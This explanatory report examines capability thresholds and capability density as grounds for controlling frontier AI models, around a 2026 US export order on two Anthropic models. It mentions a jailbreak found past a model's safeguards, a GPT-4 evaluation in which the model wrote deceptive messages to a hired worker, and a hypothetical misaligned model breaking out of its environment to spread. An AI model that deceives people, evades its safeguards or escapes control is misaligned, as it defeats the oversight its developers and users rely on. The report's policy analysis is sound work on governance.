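# Capability thresholds and capability density as grounds for controlling frontier AI models

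## What capability thresholds are, and the June 2026 case that tested them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an artificial intelligence model becomes subject to a duty or restriction. These range from reporting to a regulator to a ban on serving foreign customers. Governments and AI companies apply the thresholds mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. They worry that a very able model might let its users, for instance, break into computer networks or design a dangerous virus.

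People who want some control over frontier AI models disagree about what should trigger it. One camp thinks a single dangerous ability is enough. Another looks at how many consequential abilities one model combines, which this report calls capability density. A third considers only what the model adds to what people could already do, and a fourth would rather regulate companies or users than models. The US government brought this disagreement into the open in June 2026, when it restricted two models made by the American company Anthropic, then let both return within three weeks.

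### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in mid-May 2026, each from a different company. Within two months, two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had released stronger ones. A law that regulates "frontier models" therefore needs a definition that still works as models improve. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper that compares American and European attempts to define the term, adds a further difficulty: developers cannot readily predict everything such a model will be able to do, and may not know even once it is finished.

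A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people send requests over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API). A model used this way is called a callable model.

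The difference is large for a regulator because the provider of a callable model can monitor its use, tighten its safeguards, drop a customer or switch it off. Nobody can do any of this to weights that strangers have already downloaded. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that a foreign customer who uses a model hosted in the United States gains access to a capability but does not possess the technology. Much of the legal trouble in June came from this distinction between access and possession.

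Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model without removing its ability to give that help. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers in real time and block the ones that look harmful. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a classifier that can pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also reviews whole accounts, since a pattern of requests may reveal an intent that no single request does.

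A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which release one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which release a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so that a user who narrowly gets past them still receives only harmless answers. As a result, the system sometimes refuses ordinary customers' legitimate requests. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, and Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, agrees that no developer can do so at present.

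Anyone who sets a capability threshold must therefore decide whether to measure the model with or without its safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took the stricter approach. A model with the listed dangerous abilities met its definition even if the developer had added safeguards. Under that rule, two products built on the same model would always fall on the same side of the threshold, however differently they behaved for users.

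### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Most existing law avoids this problem by using a compute threshold, a stated amount of training computation that stands in for ability. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The European duties for models above the threshold include cybersecurity and reporting requirements. Developers covered by the two state laws must report incidents and publish transparency reports that include risk assessments.

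Counting operations is practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply, and an inspector can check it afterwards with little dispute. *Legal Considerations* objects that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, and very capable models begin to fall below the line. The line can also catch too many models to identify a frontier. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed the European line by June 2025 and only a handful the American one, but that some 239 may exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

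California's legislators ran into both problems with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The May 2024 version covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that a developer could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was a capability threshold, and it would have widened the law's reach as training grew more efficient. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that test and added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. Because computing tends to get cheaper, the new condition would have narrowed the law's reach over time. The European legislators kept both kinds of test. Their law covers any model above its compute threshold, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

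Capability thresholds themselves are more common in company policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, defines them as levels at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. Governments have tried the same approach in broader language. Biden's order gave three examples of abilities that would count: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws against many targets, and evading human control by deception.

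Definitions of this kind target the right thing, but nobody can apply them until someone has built and tested a model, and phrases such as "substantially easier" leave the tester a good deal of discretion. Biden's order paired its broad definition with a temporary compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so that companies would have a definite rule to follow while officials worked out the details.

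### Two meanings of "capability density"

In technical writing about AI, capability density means how much ability a model has for its size, so a small model that matches a large one is denser. In arguments about control, the phrase can instead mean the degree to which many consequential capabilities are gathered in one callable model. The rest of this report uses the second meaning, which has no settled definition. Nobody is known to have introduced the phrase into policy in this sense, and no government or company is known to have adopted it as a test.

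Capability density does not fit neatly into either kind of threshold. A compute threshold captures it only indirectly, because more training tends to raise many abilities at once. Company policies usually set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities in each field, so a model that falls slightly short in both cybersecurity and biology crosses neither threshold. Whether the combination should have its own threshold is disputed, and the models that Anthropic released in June 2026 are a good test case.

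### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, the practice of questioning a model on a massive scale to train a rival on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. In Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic had begun in April with a predecessor called Mythos Preview.

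The launch post is detailed, but it is the seller's own account. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, including the ability to carry out several stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to movement through a network. The company also tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's models did better than sophisticated models built for protein work, even though the company had not trained its models for the task. The same underlying model led on nearly all the benchmarks that Anthropic reported, in fields as different as software engineering and financial analysis.

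This was about as dense a model, in the policy sense, as any company had put on general sale. However, its safeguards partly separated its sensitive capabilities by limiting who could use each one. Cyber defenders would get the model with only its cybersecurity safeguards off, and selected biologists would later get it with only its biology and chemistry safeguards off. The general public would get it with both sets of safeguards on.

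The outcome then depended on whether the safeguards held. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. His central demand, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), was that until further notice Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide, or to any foreign person wherever located. This included "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.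 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The order did not cover American customers, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running. These facts are well documented. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its earlier article, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order's requirements in the same way as the letter.

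The reasons are much less clear. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He did not explain what those users would do with them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet barred every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Bloomberg noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order named two models but did not identify any capability threshold they had passed.

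Lutnick's legal authority was doubtful because customers could use Fable 5 without holding its weights. Export rules were developed for things that move from one party to another. Weights can move this way, and they are the technology itself, but Fable 5's never left Anthropic's control. The Harvard essay notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as its release. The department would most likely reply that if a rival can reconstruct a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation, then access comes close to transfer. The essay finds this argument weak because the department's own rules do not treat releasing machine-readable software to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct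 the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more generous to the government. Writing three days after the order, before the letter was public, he thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign use. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

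### What set it off

Almost all public accounts of the events behind the letter come from unnamed officials and interested parties. The best-supported claim is that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that their report reached the government. Anthropic says so itself, and several news organisations reported it independently. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the warning to officials, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

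The seriousness of the finding is disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow and its results minor, and said other public models could produce the same results. Sacks was defending the government's action and Anthropic its product, and the Amazon report that might settle the dispute is not public. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions one security researcher who saw the underlying work and described it as defensive research, which gives Anthropic's account some support. An open letter from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asking the government to lift the restrictions offers weaker support, since few of them can have seen the report.

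The two sides also disagree about whether the government tried something milder first. An unnamed official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks said that officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites another unnamed official, who blamed the company's "recklessness". But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if the request to pause came after the launch. No published document shows when officials made the request or exactly what they asked for.

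Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gives another account, unrelated to jailbreaks, in which officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer says a related report, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, rests on a single source. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If this was a real motive, it would fit the letter's wording better than the Amazon report does, because the letter was about who might end up using the models.

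Politics also makes the case harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein reports that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but it does mean that nobody can safely infer a general standard from the restriction of these two models.

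### The return of the models

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. He wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide the model to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

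For four days, then, about a hundred organisations could use the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, while the public could not use it even with them. Since both products used the same model, the order in which access returned makes more sense as a judgement about users than about capability. The government was willing to trust a list of known institutions with the model's full ability, but did not yet trust classifiers to keep that ability from everyone else.

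On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 from 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted, though Anthropic continued to give more partners access in coordination with the government. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange for the withdrawal to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to help write standards for later models.

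Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which by its own figures stopped the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but blocked more harmless requests in routine programming. The company added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of that verdict from Anthropic, which had an interest in repeating it. Lutnick said only that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, the sole subject of the original order.

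### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

While Anthropic was negotiating, officials took a gentler approach to its main competitor, OpenAI. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that, according to Fortune (2026), asked for a voluntary arrangement under which companies could give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. On 26 June it released the model as a limited preview to around 20 companies.

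OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the preview at the government's request. It is less clear how much choice the company had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and Quartz (2026) reported that the model drew federal scrutiny partly because of its abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

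GPT-5.6 is in one respect the more instructive of the two cases, because a published capability threshold existed and the model was below it. OpenAI tested Sol, the strongest version, on the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It still released the model in stages, and gave reasons besides the government's request. It wrote that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that Sol was a broad step up in capability. A leading developer thus acknowledged that a test in one field may miss something about a model's overall capability, though this falls well short of a theory of capability density.

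The executive order gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for assessing cyber capabilities and deciding which systems were "covered frontier models". As described, that designation concerned only cyber capabilities. Hoefer, writing in the first days of the Anthropic dispute, thought the government already had much of what it needed, since CAISI was testing frontier models under agreements with the major developers. He thought it still lacked a published rule linking test results to consequences.

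The events of June suggested several possible rules for which findings about a model justify controlling it, but no way to choose among them. Officials may have acted because the model had a dangerous ability, because someone had found a way past its safeguards, or because the wrong people might use it. GPT-5.6 drew attention for its combined strength in several fields. Each of these grounds would cover a different set of models, and a developer reading the public record in July 2026 could not have worked out which one would lead officials to send the next letter.

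## The view that any model with a dangerous capability should be controlled

The simplest reason for controlling a model is that it can do something dangerous. If tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks, people who hold this view think the government knows enough to act, even if a rival's model can do the same or a skilled team could do it without AI. Hoefer calls this the capability-based approach and contrasts it with an incremental-risk approach, under which officials must first show that the model materially expands what an adversary could already do. Anthropic took the incremental-risk approach in June when it argued that other public models could produce the results in Amazon's report. Supporters of the capability-based approach could accept that claim and still want the model restricted.

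### Why not wait for proof

The main argument for this view is that governments should risk restricting too many models rather than too few, because only the first mistake can be undone. A government that restricts a harmless model can lift the restriction later, as the Commerce Department did after 18 days. It has no comparable remedy if it lets a dangerous capability spread because, as Hoefer puts it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

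The strength of this argument depends on how a developer offers the model. It applies fully to open weights. For a model that users access through the provider, a late decision still does some good, but the provider cannot recover stolen weights, a rival model distilled from its own, or a working exploit that a user has already obtained. Temporary mistakes also do harm. The June shutdown, for example, deprived defenders of a tool they were using to find software flaws.

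Proving that a capability is new also takes time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the frontier companies in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If an agency spent several months establishing that a capability was new, another company might have matched it by then. Critics can use the same figure to argue that restricting one American company's model might keep the capability from adversaries for only a few months.

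Competition between developers gives a further reason, which Hoefer does not discuss. If officials count only what a model adds to existing dangers, then once one company releases a dangerous capability, a second company's model with the same capability adds little. Each careless release would therefore lower the standard for the next, whereas a fixed capability threshold would stay the same whatever competitors released. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pressure on companies' own policies, where one developer's adoption of weaker conditions gives the others a reason to do the same. They note that OpenAI already takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses risk.

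The remaining argument is that a capability threshold is easier to apply. To find out whether a model has a capability, an agency needs the model and a good test. To find out whether the capability is new, the agency must also know what other models can do, including foreign ones, and what skilled people can do with ordinary tools. Hoefer questions whether the agencies have the expertise for this. By contrast, CAISI has already examined what frontier models can do with their safeguards removed. Developers would also find a capability threshold easier to follow, because they can test their own models but not their rivals' unreleased ones.

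Hoefer treats this convenience partly as a warning that agencies may adopt the broader rule because it is less work, even if it isn't the better one. Ease of administration is a good reason to choose between two rules that are about equally sound, but it doesn't show that the rules are equally sound.

### How companies write their thresholds

Company policies show what capability thresholds look like in practice. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cybersecurity wording in the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

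OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with the help of tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

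Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it improves attackers' performance enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company must then consider stronger security for the model's weights and review its safeguards before releasing the model.

The Anthropic policy that Anterola and colleagues examined has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy described the abilities that worried it, such as discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, but left the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards undecided. Anthropic dropped the cyber category in version 3.0 (February 2026). It still tests for these abilities, but no result commits it to act. Four months later, Anthropic adopted cyber safeguards for Fable 5, which nobody could have predicted from this policy.

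OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would result. A model that can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably hardened company network reaches OpenAI's High level, whoever has access to it. Google DeepMind would also have to judge how much additional harm would follow, which may be very little if only twenty vetted security firms can use the model. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the same ability can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The reverse is possible in principle, since a model that cannot complete an attack alone might help so many criminals with one difficult step that it causes severe harm without reaching High.

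Google DeepMind's outcome threshold differs from the incremental-risk approach because its baseline is a world "without generative AI", which excludes competing models. A model that only matched its rivals could therefore still cross the threshold.

OpenAI's 2025 framework takes a similar approach to biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High level if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as AI improves. The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI attaches the same duties to these levels as to the cyber levels.

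Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for such weapons is again based on an outcome, in this case severe additional harm from a model helping people with low or moderate resources. The threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was closer to OpenAI's wording and applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to protect its weights more strongly and add safeguards against misuse.

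The companies also have thresholds for AI research, because a model that can do this work might speed up the arrival of stronger models and leave less time to test them. OpenAI defines its High level by an ability. The model must be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One test for its Critical level is instead an outcome, a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind has a threshold of each kind. The outcome threshold is met if AI has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, and the ability threshold is met if a model can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

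Anterola and colleagues think that one measure could cover all three companies' wording on AI research. An assessor would quantify the normal rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This would be easier to audit than a company's private judgement. However, the trend breaks only after progress has accelerated, and supporters of capability thresholds want to act before then.

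### Executive Order 14409

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, which gave examples of dangerous abilities. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a narrower capability threshold. Under the order, classified tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

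The order has no other definition of a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model with exceptional biological skills and mediocre hacking skills would not qualify.

The label has modest consequences. The government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access to the model before its release to "other trusted partners", and for help in choosing those partners, but the developer may decline. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The government also wants some defenders to have models with this label. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

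Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain licences. He relied on export law, so the requirement did not formally contradict the order, in which Trump had disclaimed a licensing power only under that section. But a developer could cooperate fully with the voluntary process and still face a compulsory restriction from another department. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system.

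The White House said it had completed the framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration still had not released the framework, and Conner found it still unreleased in mid-October.

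The public knows about the final definition only from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition, and that the framework excludes open models. If this is right, the framework fits poorly with the argument about irreversible mistakes. Releasing an open-weight model is the one decision a developer can never take back, so a review beforehand would be most valuable there.

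The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects instead that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, while federal agencies keep the final decision. Keeping test questions secret may be justified, since developers could train a model to pass a published test, but there seems to be less reason to hide the general level of ability that triggers a review. A developer cannot plan around a threshold it does not know, and nobody else can check whether officials apply it consistently.

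### Amodei's proposal to block releases and training

Under the executive order, developers still decide whether to train and release a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed giving the government a veto. He outlined legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

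- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees.
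- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build later ones.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants it to use this power only through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a standard the June order did not meet.

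The proposal goes further than those the leading companies made a few months earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens this to aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not let an evaluator block deployment.

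Giving regulators power over training makes sense if a model can cause permanent harm before its release. Someone might steal the weights, or the developer might lose control of the model during internal use. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. But a regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet. To block a training run, officials would have to rely on forecasts, perhaps based on the planned amount of computation and the abilities of earlier models. Such forecasts are a weaker basis for control than the capability-based approach normally has.

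Amodei also would not block a release because of a capability alone. Under his proposal, the government would use frontier status to decide which models to test, and risk to decide which ones to stop. He argues that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards and on how well the developer tests them, so a very capable model with good safeguards could pass.

Amodei does not want a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but objected that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful developers can make the risks very small. Officials who shared Amodei's confidence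 would probably find fewer risks unacceptable, and so use the veto less. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that would impose the same delays on his competitors as on Anthropic.

This is still an outline, and its prospects are doubtful. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

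### Would the rule cover every frontier model?

Hoefer worries mainly that the capability-based approach is too broad. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers, and the genetic predictions that Anthropic tested can likewise be used for good or harm. If any such ability were enough to justify control, officials would in effect be controlling all frontier models.

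One answer is to set the level high, as OpenAI does with its Critical level, which even GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach. But the argument about irreversible mistakes is a reason to act early, and officials who wait for a model to reach something like Critical may act late.

There is also little evidence about where the level should be. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from estimates of expected harm. For cybersecurity, they could calculate one only with values they chose for illustration. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical minimum.

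A more promising answer is to match the restrictions to the level of hazard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have federal agencies define and publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would matter less if the lowest level included every frontier model, because the requirements at that level could be light. A voluntary 30-day review is tolerable even if it covers many models, but an export ban like the one in June, applied just as widely, would cut foreign customers off from most American frontier models.

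Even if the consequences are graded, most new models may in two years reach a level that only one reaches this year, just as more and more models pass a fixed compute threshold. Officials must then either control them all or raise the level. If defences have improved enough to make the ability harmless, raising the level is easy to justify. Otherwise the obvious justification is that the ability is now widely available, which is the incremental-risk argument. The reported "state-of-the-art" condition in the White House framework would have a similar effect, since a model might no longer qualify once better ones appeared. An agency that chose a capability threshold to avoid surveying the world's models would probably have to survey them anyway each time it revised the level.

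## The view that many capabilities in one model are a separate risk

Companies usually set a separate threshold for each field, so a model can be fairly good at finding software flaws, at chemistry, at persuasion and at carrying out long plans without crossing any threshold. People who worry about capability density think such a model may be more dangerous than its individual scores suggest, because one user can combine all its abilities.

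Harmful projects often need several abilities. A blackmailer, for example, has to break into a network, recognise which files matter and negotiate with the victim. But the blackmailer could use a separate tool for each step, so the need for several abilities does not alone justify singling out dense models. Supporters of the density view must also show that harm is more likely when one model has all the abilities than when the same person gets them from different places.

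Having many capabilities in one model might be a separate risk in five ways. The model could remove the handovers between the stages of a project, or replace specialists who might refuse to take part. It could run the whole project many times at once. A single failure of its safeguards could expose every capability behind them, and a thief who copied the model would get them all. The writers who come closest to these points were mostly writing about something else, so their arguments should be distinguished from the ones the density view needs.

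### Earlier versions of the idea

The closest statement of this view is a short passage in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, whose 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning, and wrote that the riskiest scenarios "will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together". They left the question of which combinations would be worst to further research. In the meantime, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile, meaning its abilities across different fields, would be enough to cause extreme harm if the model were misused or misaligned. By extreme harm they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

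They also observed that the user can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks, or get it from other people or other AI systems. If a model has four of the five abilities a project needs and its user has the fifth, together they may be as dangerous as a model with all five. The passage therefore supports the claim that combinations of abilities are dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous inside one model.

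That claim is easier to defend for a misaligned model acting on its own, which has no user to supply the capabilities it lacks. To spread itself, for example, the model might have to break out of its environment, earn money and buy computing power. But it might still find people to help it. In an evaluation of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

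Which combinations of capabilities matter still seems to be a largely open question. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes the closest existing tests as specific to one vendor, limited to a single capability, or reported as separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile. This description helps justify the proposed framework, which is a reason for caution, but it fits company policies, which set separate thresholds for each field.

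Aguirre (2025), a physics professor who wants to prevent the development of uncontrollable AI, based the policy in *Keep the Future Human* on a different combination. He argued that the most acute risks come from systems with high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless. A system that lacked one of the three properties would get a safe harbour, and its developer would be liable only if at fault.

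Aguirre uses "generality" to mean the range of tasks a system can do, dangerous or not. A very capable and general model that took no independent action could qualify for his safe harbour, even though a malicious person could still use it at every stage of a project. He thought that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive. So he does not treat the number of dangerous abilities in a model as the source of the risk. Dangerous abilities may still be hard to keep apart because, according to Aguirre, pushing a system very hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

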